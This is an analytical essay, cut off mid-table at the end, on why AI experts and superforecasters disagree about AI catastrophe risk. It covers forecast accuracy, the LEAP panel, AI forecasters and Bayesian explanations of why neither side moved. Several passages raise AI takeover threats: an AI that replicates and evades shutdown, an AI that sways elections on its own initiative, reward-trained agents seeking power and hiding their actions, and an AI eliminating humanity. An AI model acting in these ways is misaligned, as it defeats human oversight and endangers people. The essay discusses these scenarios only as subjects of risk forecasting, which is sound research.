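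Blake questioned why an AI that wanted to be rid of people would hurry. If it were effectively immortal, it could sterilize humanity slowly and would have no reason to finish by the end of the century. An FRI moderator suggested that it might hurry because the expansion of the universe puts some resources out of reach every year, and because people who had built one such AI might build a rival. Flint answered that an AI in a hurry for resources should leave Earth quickly, since nearly all of them are elsewhere.

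The survey makes it possible to compare the effect of a later deadline with the effect of a broader definition of harm:

| Question | Concerned | Skeptics | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 208 |
| Any of the six harms by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 6.5 |
| Any of the six harms by 3023 | 40% | 30% | 1.6 |

Broadening the definition while keeping the same deadline reduces the odds ratio from 208 to 6.5. Extending the deadline by 923 years, to 3023, then reduces it to 1.6. Most of the apparent agreement therefore comes from counting milder harms rather than from waiting longer. The order of these steps may matter, because extra time might also have narrowed the gap on extinction alone, but FRI did not ask for forecasts of extinction alone by 3023.

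Different expectations about timing are unlikely to explain the whole disagreement about whether AI will intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, to which the concerned group gave a 12% chance and the skeptics 0.02%. Suppose that only an AI able to displace humans could do it, and that both groups agreed on how dangerous such an AI would be. A concerned participant who expects displacement by 2045 must give it at least a 50% chance by 2100, so the 12% forecast implies that the danger, once such an AI exists, is between 12% and 24%. A skeptic who agreed about the danger could only reach 0.02% by putting the chance of displacement by 2100 below 1 in 500. The skeptics would have to be extraordinarily confident to do that, given that they put a 90% chance on AI outperforming humans at nearly all mental work by the same date. At least some of the gap must come from different beliefs about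 what goals such an AI would have and whether it could kill everyone.

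## Which side's forecasts have held up

Many skeptics expected AI to change the world slowly, and events have begun to test that part of their case. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters also expected slower progress than the experts did, and some of those forecasts could be checked by 2025.

### Scoring the first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and progress in AI. To compare accuracy across these subjects, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reported it in standard deviations, a measure of the ordinary spread between participants. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the middle forecaster in a field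 of 100 and the one seven places higher, and chance could easily have produced a difference that small.

Both groups forecast far better than the educated members of the public whom FRI also tested. The public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, and only about 3% of participants would score lower.

Neither the typical expert nor the typical superforecaster beat two simple rules, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. FRI attributes this to the many questions about rare events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

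Superforecasters usually start from how often something has happened before, which is similar to predicting no change. This approach was sound for most of the 38 questions but worked poorly for AI.

### Four results in AI

Three of the AI questions asked how well language models would score on standard tests: MATH (problems from school mathematics competitions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's top school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes.

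| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

In 2022 the median expert expected AI to win the Olympiad medal in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. AI won it in 2025, five years before the experts' date and ten years before the superforecasters'. Both groups underestimated AI progress on all four questions, the superforecasters by more each time.

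Bayes's rule gives a rough idea of how much these results should count. Suppose somebody in 2022 thought the experts' and the superforecasters' pictures of AI progress were equally likely to be right. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios in the last column would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts' picture. If the four count as a single piece of evidence, the odds are just under 3 to 1. The right figure is probably much closer to 3 than to 65, because the results are far from independent. The same general improvement in language models lies behind all four, so anyone who underestimated it would have missed every question.

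On the climate questions, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million for the superforecasters and 0.60 million for the experts.

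The experts expected faster technical change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate, but were closer to the truth only on AI. The climate results fit a warning from Tetlock and colleagues that specialists may exaggerate the importance of their own subject. The AI specialists were different people from the climate specialists, so they could still have known something about language models that the superforecasters did not. But a general tendency to expect fast change, which happened to be right for AI, would also explain the scores.

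### Short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk

FRI sorted participants into quarters by short-run accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so short-run accuracy gave no reason to trust either the more worried or the less worried side.

Correlations run from −1 to 1, and small ones are hard to detect in a group this size. With all 169 participants, a conventional test has an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.21, but only about a 25% chance of detecting one of 0.1. With only the 111 people who finished the tournament, the true correlation would have to be about 0.26 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

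Luck makes a real link between skill and worry even harder to detect. Each participant's score came from at most 38 questions, and most people answered only some of them. If half of the variation in scores was luck, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear in the data as about 0.21, and the test would miss it one time in five even with the full sample. FRI's result therefore makes a strong link unlikely but leaves a modest one possible in either direction.

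FRI found no sign that participants who were more accurate on real events gave lower estimates of the risk. This weakens one argument for the lower estimates, which is that they came from the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts.

### What an error about speed is worth

In 2022, superforecasters expected advanced AI to arrive years later than experts did. In 2023, skeptics expected a long delay between capable models and AI that decides what happens in the world. People whose forecast of AI's success in a mathematics contest was ten years too late may well have placed other advances too late, so a low estimate of the risk by 2100 that depends on delay should rise.

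In the survey after the tournament, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070 multiplied the superforecasters' odds of extinction by about 4.5. A much earlier arrival would presumably raise them further, but even if the superforecasters fully accepted the experts' view on timing, their estimates would remain well below the experts'. The experts also underestimated the pace of AI progress, so they have reason to raise their own estimates, though by less.

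A skeptic can also argue that accuracy in forecasting test scores is weak evidence of accuracy in forecasting extinction. A MATH score depends mostly on data, computing power and better training. Extinction would depend on an AI's goals, how people react to the first disasters, and whether any threat could reach all eight billion people. None of the four results is evidence about these factors.

The skeptics have been right about some aspects of AI's pace. Several of them expected companies and governments to adopt AI slowly, however capable it became. Todd (2026), reviewing 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, points out that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by now.

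The superforecasters reached their low number for extinction largely as they reached a late date for the Olympiad medal, by asking how fast things usually change and how often they go badly wrong. If that method fails on AI, their good record on elections and currency rates gives little reason to trust their extinction forecast. Still, the failure so far is moderate. Giving a 2.3% chance to something that then happens is a bad miss, but even a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes one about once in 43 such forecasts.

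### The same groups, asked again

FRI can now ask experts and superforecasters about AI repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organizations who make forecasts every month. Its co-authors include Tetlock, Karger and Narayanan, the critic of extinction forecasts. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030 and to use 7% of the country's electricity.

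LEAP asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public many of the same questions. Its *Wave 2* (2025), which covered August and September 2025, included 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. They are a much broader group than the tournament's AI specialists and are less likely to have entered their field because they feared AI.

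Superforecasters again expected slower progress than experts did, and Todd, who sits on the panel, found that both groups had underestimated it. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and experts were somewhat closer. Superforecasters thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies' annualized revenue passed $100 billion in July. Todd himself predicted faster progress than most, but his forecasts were also too low. He expected AI to solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026, and the best score was 94% by September.

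Forecasters did better on some other lists of questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers test scores at the end of 2025. Most of the median forecasts were close, though forecasters expected too much on one test. The main exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill. These forecasts covered a shorter period, so small errors about the trend had less time to compound.

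Superforecasters expected faster AI progress than experts did on one subject, forecasting itself. LEAP asked when AI would beat superforecasters at ForecastBench, FRI's test of forecasting skill. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports median dates of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Many of the superforecasters added that such a win would not mean much, partly because so many of the test's questions are about weather, sports and financial data. Still, the group that knew the task best expected AI to master it soonest, just as AI experts had expected faster progress in AI overall than superforecasters did.

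In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked the panel to answer a question from its first wave again. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the superforecasters' answers had shifted more than the experts' in less than a year. Bayes's rule would predict a larger shift in the group that AI had surprised more. The shift also shows that superforecasters will change their minds about AI in response to news, although months of argument had failed to persuade them.

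### Catastrophe, asked again in 2026

LEAP began without questions on extreme risk. The Forecasting Research Institute told a reader of its *Introducing LEAP* that it usually ran such work as separate projects but would add some risk questions later. It added them in the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

In this wave, a global catastrophe means that over a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and the AI version requires that AI directly cause it. This is close to the 2022 definition. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also asked for forecasts under two scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's answers from FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and, for the middle row, its *Automating Catastrophic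 Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts' odds of a catastrophe by 2100 are about 5.4 times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. The superforecasters' odds of extinction rose by a factor of 4.5 when they assumed early AGI. The two groups therefore seem to give speed about the same weight, though the comparison is approximate because the outcomes and dates differ.

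In the 2022 tournament, AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and superforecasters put it at 2.13%. The LEAP experts put it at 5%, which is somewhat closer to the superforecasters when measured in odds. Perhaps four years of public debate and new regulation had reassured specialists. But LEAP surveyed different people, and a panel with 60 economists and 97 think-tank researchers may never have been as worried as 30 AI specialists recruited for a tournament on existential risk. Narayanan and Kapoor had suggested that the high numbers depended heavily on who was asked, and this comparison gives their view some support but does not settle the question.

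FRI's highlights from the wave give only the experts' medians for catastrophe, so they do not show whether the old gap with superforecasters has closed. They do compare the groups on a smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both put a quarter of that probability before 2031, which implies a chance of roughly 16% to 18% by then.

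Superforecasters were, if anything, more worried than the experts about an event on this scale. The same pattern appeared when superforecasters reviewed Carlsmith's report. They came close to his estimate of the chance of a trillion-dollar accident but disagreed with him about whether it would grow. In their written reasons for wave nine, forecasters again disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws first.

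Both groups also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. FRI did not count this because the models had already been released. The suspension is still modest evidence for the view of the skeptics, who had always expected governments to intervene.

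*Prioritizing risks from AI* surveyed 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. LEAP's experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. These forecasts are compatible because the surveys defined catastrophe differently. The first counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, while LEAP's threshold is more than 800 million deaths.

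### AI systems as forecasters

By 2026, people could also consult AI forecasters. An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary language model inside a program that makes it divide a question into parts, search for information and combine several attempts into one probability. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked one such system how likely it was that the rate of colds and other respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It gave a probability of 7%, citing 212 sources, after five minutes and at a cost of $8. A second company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%.

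The first system's reasoning resembled Flint's case against extinction. It listed things that would all have to succeed, including a vaccine or spray against more than 200 viruses and wide public adoption, and concluded that success was unlikely. The three answers agree closely, but nobody will know until 2040 whether they are right. All three forecasters may share the habit of judging an outcome unlikely because it depends on many steps.

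On questions with known outcomes, AI has quickly caught up with superforecasters. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* found superforecasters modestly ahead on ForecastBench. Nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction websites, which often call for judgment about one-off events. If that system and the superforecasters were equally accurate overall, a gap as large as the one FRI measured would arise by chance about 41% of the time.

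The forecasting website Metaculus runs a more direct contest between humans and AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The latest margin was far from statistically significant, though humans still took the top four places in the individual ranking. The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with one of the companies building these systems, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a year earlier he thought AI could not compete on social and political questions, but that he has since changed his mind.

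Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim that AI systems have matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. Its *Not So Fast* objects that FRI compares improving AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in July 2024, when they worked mostly alone and seldom updated. FRI admits that the comparison grows less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy prediction market prices, since the forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

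*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of ForecastBench's scores, gives that suspicion some support. It examined 527 forecasters and found that none reliably beat the market prices supplied with the questions. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A system that stays near a good market price will look expert, but that skill would not carry over to forecasting a catastrophe in 2100, for which there is no comparable price.

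AI forecasters have two other weaknesses that bear directly on AI risk. After talking to people at FRI, Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems have been worse at conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one event is if another happens. The experts he spoke to still thought superforecasters were better at these. AI systems, like human forecasters, have also underestimated AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September.

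### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) began using such systems to forecast catastrophe in the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), the project Harford described. It runs every week (FRI, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). Four leading models each choose their own web searches, read what they find, and submit probabilities with a short justification. FRI publishes the median. At launch, the models were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

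On 10 September their median for a catastrophe with AI as the immediate cause was 0.01% within a year, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. AIRO uses almost the same threshold as LEAP, the death of at least a tenth of humanity, and has a separate question about the loss of human control over the world. The annual risk implied by these forecasts rises steeply, from 0.01% in the first 12 months to an average of about 0.14% between late 2027 and the end of 2030, and roughly double that over the next two decades.

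The four sets of forecasts for 2100 come from people, and machines, asked at different times:

| Forecaster | When asked | AI catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament's AI experts | 2022 | 12% |
| Tournament's superforecasters | 2022 | 2.13% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | 5% |
| AIRO's models | September 2026 | 12.3% |

The AI models' estimates of the risk are almost the same as those of the tournament's AI experts, even though the models match superforecasters on ordinary questions. The models are not impartial, because their estimates partly reflect human ones. They learned from text in which people had argued about this risk for years, and they can look up FRI's published forecasts when they search. Their estimates may be too low if the models underestimate AI progress, as forecasters generally do, since each model raised its estimate for 2030 by a factor of about 1.4 when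 it assumed faster progress. The estimates may be too high if worried people write more about AI risk than calm people do.

If no catastrophe has happened by 2030, that outcome will barely separate the models' forecasts from those of LEAP's experts, because the experts gave it 99.7% and the models 99.53%. A few of FRI's tournament questions due that year are better tests. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential early book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, affirms by 2030 that AGI exists. The tournament's experts gave that 9% and the superforecasters 1%, a tenfold difference in odds.

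The models' forecasts also differed from one another. Opus 5's forecast for a catastrophe by 2050 was 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra's was 7.5%, a difference in odds of about five times. The odds given by the tournament's experts and superforecasters for a catastrophe by 2100 had differed by about six times. Unlike those two groups, the models did not have different careers, friends or reading habits, and both could search the same web on the same day.

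## Why neither side moved

In the 2023 study from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), the two groups' final estimates differed by a factor of 208, even after eight weeks of arguing on one forum and learning to state each other's case. Ignorance of the other side's arguments therefore explains little of the gap. Even two AI models that could search the same web on the same day gave odds of a catastrophe that differed by a factor of five. Perhaps the groups began with different estimates, or people looked for evidence that suited them. Each side may also have trusted only its own experts, or had its own idea of what counts as evidence. More than one of these explanations may be true, but they lead to different predictions.

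### The same evidence from different starting points

Suppose someone makes a discovery that would be ten times as likely in a world where AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 as in one where it won't. The median skeptic began the 2023 study at 0.1%, and the discovery would raise that probability to about 1%. The median concerned participant began at 25% and would rise to about 77%.

| | Before | After |
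|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | 0.1% | 0.99% |
| Concerned participant | 25% | 77% |
| Gap in percentage points | 24.9 | 75.9 |
| Odds ratio | 333 | 333 |

Both people have used Bayes's rule correctly and agree about what the discovery means, yet the ratio between their odds has not changed. The gap in percentage points has tripled, so an onlooker might conclude that the skeptic had ignored strong evidence. Bringing the skeptic to 25% would take evidence 333 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, and the same evidence would push the concerned participant to 99.1%.

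The 2023 debate offered nothing nearly as strong. Rosenberg and colleagues write that the participants started with different priors and got little new evidence from discussions and online comments. People should not change their minds on hearing an argument they have already weighed. By contrast, one scholar from another adversarial collaboration told Isch and colleagues that joint studies had shown when each side's intuition held.

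If the two groups differed only in their starting estimates, shared evidence should move both in the same direction and by a similar factor. In the 2022 tournament both medians fell, though the AI experts' fell further. In 2023 the medians moved in opposite directions, which suggests that a few people learned something from their opponents, or that some of the news surprised only one side. With 11 people in each group, this is weak evidence either way.

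This explanation also leaves open where the starting points came from. Agreement under Aumann's theorem depends on a shared prior, and *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a paper about groups in which any one member can act alone, calls that assumption problematic. But by 2022 each forecaster's starting estimate already reflected years of reading about technology, history and AI, and decisions about what much of it meant.

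### When people read the same evidence differently

People who see enough of the same evidence will usually converge, however much they disagreed at first, if they agree on what each piece of evidence means. Without that agreement, they may never converge.

Ruth and Tom, the two mechanics, now both think there is a 50% chance that a seal has failed. They have a tester with a red light and a green light, but the label has worn off, so red could mean either a failed seal or a sound one. Either way, the tester is right 90% of the time. Ruth is 95% sure that red means a failed seal, and Tom is 95% sure that it means a sound one. They test the seal a thousand times and see red about 900 times.

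That result means either that the seal has failed and red means failure, or that the seal is sound and red means sound. The odds of a failed seal are now 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1, for Ruth and 1 to 19 for Tom. They started with the same estimate, saw the same thousand results and made no mistake, yet Ruth's odds are now 361 times Tom's. Another thousand tests would not help, because the lights would show the same pattern in either case. Ruth and Tom could settle the matter by trying the tester on an engine whose seal they had already inspected.

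No civilization is known to have built a machine more intelligent than itself, so forecasters of extinction cannot check which early signs came before disaster and which came before a good outcome.

Participants' conditional forecasts show how differently they interpreted some signs. Vincent and Stella, both in the concerned group, considered a year of economic growth above 15%. Vincent's forecasts imply that such growth would multiply the odds of catastrophe by 3.5, while Stella's imply that it would divide them by 11. Seeing such growth would not bring the two into agreement unless one of them changed their mind about what it meant.

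Other signs were less ambiguous. Flint, a skeptic who put the risk at 1.1%, and Riley, a concerned participant who put it at 30%, both forecast the question about AI that can replicate and evade shutdown. They almost agree about what a "yes" would mean, since it would multiply Flint's odds by 1.18 and Riley's by 1.26. But Flint gave "yes" a 1% chance and Riley gave it 55%, so a "no" would barely change Flint's odds and would cut Riley's by about a quarter. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the answer should remove 23% of this pair's disagreement, over four times as much as for the typical pair.

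People can thus interpret a sign the same way as someone on the other side, or the opposite way from someone on their own side. The median forecasts hide most of this variety.

### Searching for confirmation

In their 2025 article on the tournament, Karger and colleagues propose a less flattering explanation, that participants searched for evidence in a biased way. They write that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants had been Bayesians patiently weighing weak evidence, but less so if they mostly looked for confirmation of their views and could not soon be proven wrong.

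A mild bias of this kind could produce a very large gap. Suppose there are 16 arguments about AI risk, eight on each side, and each should double or halve the odds a reader gives to extinction. A reader who takes in all 16 ends where they began. A worried reader who takes in all eight alarming arguments but only four of the reassuring ones ends with 16 times their original odds, and a calm reader with the opposite habit ends with a sixteenth of theirs. If the two started with the same estimate, their odds are now 256 times apart, even though both considered arguments from each side.

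Karger and colleagues support their explanation with two findings. The strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and they overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

A sincere belief that the danger will come late would also produce the first finding. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous in the 2040s has no reason to make unusual forecasts about 2024. The AI models in FRI's weekly forecast show the same pattern even though they have no reputations to protect, but they may have learned a human bias from their training text.

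The second finding is better evidence of bias, but worried people may assume that others share their worry, whether or not it is justified.

In the 2023 study, the two groups disagreed enormously even about events that could be checked within seven years, such as whether the United States would require tests of AI systems before release. This is some evidence that their disagreement is not limited to forecasts nobody can check. However, seven years may be too far off for participants to worry about being proved wrong, and FRI paid them by the hour rather than for accuracy.

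Biased search should also push people further apart as they read more, since each side would keep collecting arguments for its own view. But in 2023 most of those who changed their forecasts moved toward the other group. That counts against a strong version of the explanation, though regular calls with an opponent, which people don't arrange in ordinary life, make opposing arguments harder to avoid.

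In their summary, Karger and colleagues describe both patterns in people with strong fears about AI but mention no matching test of skeptics. Such a test would check whether people with extremely low long-range estimates were also unusually calm about the near future, and whether they underestimated how worried others were. The four AI results that FRI has scored give a partial answer, because superforecasters expected slow progress on those early questions too. By the article's reasoning, that looks more like a sincere belief than one people adopt only when it is safe.

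Fear of embarrassment also affects the two sides differently. Someone who forecasts a 0.1% risk by 2100 is almost sure to look right, even if the true risk is 5%, while someone who forecasts 25% expects to look wrong three times out of four. A forecaster who cared mostly about reputation would therefore choose a low number, so it is odd to look for this bias only among people with high forecasts.

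### Whose change of mind would count

For each group as a whole, the most informative 2030 question was about the opinions of people like themselves. The skeptics' question was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would, in 2030, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 5% or more, which would require the median odds to rise about 14-fold. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say by 2030 that they had halved their estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe. The table shows median forecasts, and "risk" is again the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100.

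| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Skeptics: chance of event | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster reaches 5% | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Three of the five researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

For the median skeptic, the superforecaster question was worth 1.15% as much as a perfect answer, compared with 0.43% for the median concerned participant. The researcher question was worth 2.43% to the concerned group and nothing to the median skeptic. Most skeptics would therefore give no weight to alignment researchers' opinions, while the concerned participants would give some to superforecasters'. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the researcher question would keep exactly the same estimate. Gus explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently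 to me", and that if they could not convince Gus now, it was unclear why their later opinions should.

The skeptics' forecasts also imply that much of the risk they see lies in scenarios where superforecasters become worried. Their median forecasts were a 5% chance that this happens and a 1% risk of extinction if it does. Multiplying the two gives 0.05%, about half of the median skeptic's original estimate. This share is approximate because the medians come from different people.

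Finding out whether the researchers became less worried would probably widen the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with Riley, who puts the risk at 30%, and Claire, a skeptic who puts it at 0.0000001%. Riley would fall to 15% if the researchers became less worried and rise to about 33.8% if they did not, while Claire would not move in either case. Riley gave a 20% chance that they would become less worried and Claire gave 1%, which FRI's method combines into about 4.8%. The answer is therefore likely to be "no", which would raise Riley's estimate, and the expected disagreement grows by 10.3% on FRI's logarithmic measure.

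Most of that growth comes from including Claire's forecast. With Riley's 20% forecast alone, the expected disagreement would grow by only 0.3%. An observer who gives both forecasts equal weight would therefore expect the answer to drive the two further apart, though Riley does not.

This result could mean that people defer to their friends. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants treated other forecasters' changes of mind as a sign of new information. If forecasters whom Gus trusts had become worried by 2030, something must have happened that would worry Gus too. A study could test between these explanations by showing people the reasons along with the change of mind. Once a skeptic has read the reasons, the number of superforecasters who accept them should matter much less, unless the skeptic is following the crowd.

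The two questions are not directly comparable, however. One is about the skeptics' peers becoming more worried, which leaves skeptics plenty of room to raise their estimates. The other is about researchers becoming less worried, and a person at 0.1% has little reason to go lower when somebody at 30% drops to 15%. A better comparison would be to ask skeptics what they would do if the researchers doubled their estimates. Gus's remark suggests that they would often do nothing, but FRI did not ask.

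People may also be poor judges of what will change their minds. The concerned participants mostly expected particular policies to make little difference to their estimates, but within two months three of them had lowered their estimates because policymakers were paying attention to AI.

### Paul Christiano in 2026

Christiano, one of the five researchers, has since published new estimates. He joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026, and his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* put the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. A steady 4% a year would add up to 11.5% over three years, so he expects the annual risk to rise. He describes the figures as subjective beliefs that show roughly how big he thinks the problem is.

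He gives two reasons. The first is that AI may soon automate the research that improves AI, which he thinks could happen in several months to several years. Six months after that, he writes, algorithms could improve more than they have in the nearly ten years since researchers invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The second is that companies train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can. In theory this could lead an agent to seek power and hide what it has done, and he thinks recent incidents suggest the problem is more than theoretical.

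In 2023 Christiano described a slower danger. He thought disaster was most likely to come from a society that could no longer function without AI, rather than from an AI that "comes out of the blue and kills everyone" (Fortune, 2023). He now assigns almost as much risk to three years as the median concerned participant gave to the rest of the century. The comparison is loose, because people might lose control of AI without going extinct, though Christiano writes that most people could die.

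Nothing in the statement suggests that he has halved his estimate. If he hasn't by 2030, the answer will be "yes" only if three of the other four researchers halve theirs. One of those four is Soares, who put the risk above 77% when he reviewed Carlsmith's report. If the answer is "no", the groups' forecasts imply that the concerned group's median will rise from 25% to 32.4% while the skeptics' stays at 0.10%. The ratio of their odds would grow from 333 to about 480.

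Even people who have followed Christiano's work for years disagree about how to read the statement. One commenter beneath it, who had resigned from a research community in which Christiano is influential, wrote that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano, to behave with less integrity. Another thought that a company director has to soften his language, so his real view might be more pessimistic than the statement suggests. The OpenAI Foundation calls him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. A reader's opinion of Christiano and of OpenAI will affect whether 15% seems too high, too low or about right, and opinions of the forecasters must have had the same effect on every forecast the two groups showed each other in 2023.

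### Theory and observed cases

Christiano cited recent incidents, the kind of argument the skeptics had asked for. Rosenberg and colleagues found that theory alone rarely persuaded the skeptics.

On two of FRI's questions, evidence that would change one group's median forecast would barely change the other's. One asked whether by 2030 an AI would, on its own initiative, change or heavily influence the result of a democratic election. If this happened, the median skeptic's risk estimate would rise from 0.10% to 1%, while the concerned group's would hardly change. The other asked whether anyone would build a capable language model that never describes violence, whatever the input, and back this up with robust theoretical reasoning. If this happened, the concerned group's median would fall from 25% to 8%, while the skeptics' would stay at 0.10%. Several concerned participants said the theoretical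 reasoning was what would reassure them, because it would mean researchers had made real progress in understanding these models.

The disagreement can be written as one about likelihood ratios. Suppose two people both think there is a 2% chance that AI will be deadly, then hear a persuasive theoretical argument that it will be and understand it equally well. Both think there is a 90% chance that such an argument would exist if the danger were real. The concerned person puts the chance at 5% if the danger were false, because they think clever people rarely build a persuasive case for a false danger. The skeptic has seen many persuasive cases fail and puts it at 60%. The argument's likelihood ratio is therefore 18 for the concerned person, whose estimate rises to 27%, and 1.5 for the skeptic, whose estimate rises to 3%.

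Machine learning researchers disagree among themselves in the same way. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the main difference is how far researchers trust abstract argument when they lack directly relevant data. In the commenter's view, the cautious ones hold back more because they doubt that some kinds of abstract argument provide any evidence than because they fear making extreme predictions. If that is right, choosing different experts for the tournament would have changed how many people were on each side without removing the disagreement.

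In the 2023 study, Blake defended the cautious view by quoting a researcher who wrote that scientists can usually check a theory by observation or by mathematics that captures the problem, but that neither was available for AI risk. The concerned participants knew that people had often predicted huge changes from technologies that turned out to matter little, and the skeptics knew that big changes sometimes come quickly. Both sides kept using their preferred methods even though they accepted that those methods could fail.

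The way both sides argued made the debate frustrating to read. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that a worried reader looking for flaws in the case for danger will find few specific refutations, and will instead see skeptics repeating that the distant future is hard to predict. A skeptical reader who wants to know exactly how the disaster would unfold will often find no answer.

The two groups differ in degree. The question about economic growth, an observable event, was more informative to the median concerned participant than any theoretical result. The most informative question for the skeptics was about opinions rather than anything an AI had done. Since both groups would move in the same direction if evaluators found dangerous abilities, they must share some theory about why those abilities matter.

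Rosenberg and colleagues don't know why people prefer one kind of evidence over another, but they mention professional training, personality and social incentives as possible reasons. The skeptics spent more time on each question, met deadlines more often and answered more email, which may mean they were more conscientious. Some early readers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experience. FRI did not measure personality, and people with demanding jobs in AI safety might miss deadlines because they are busy.

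### A study that could separate the explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Different starting points | The same news multiplies everyone's odds by about the same factor | True of Flint and Riley for a "yes" from evaluators, false of Vincent and Stella for fast growth |
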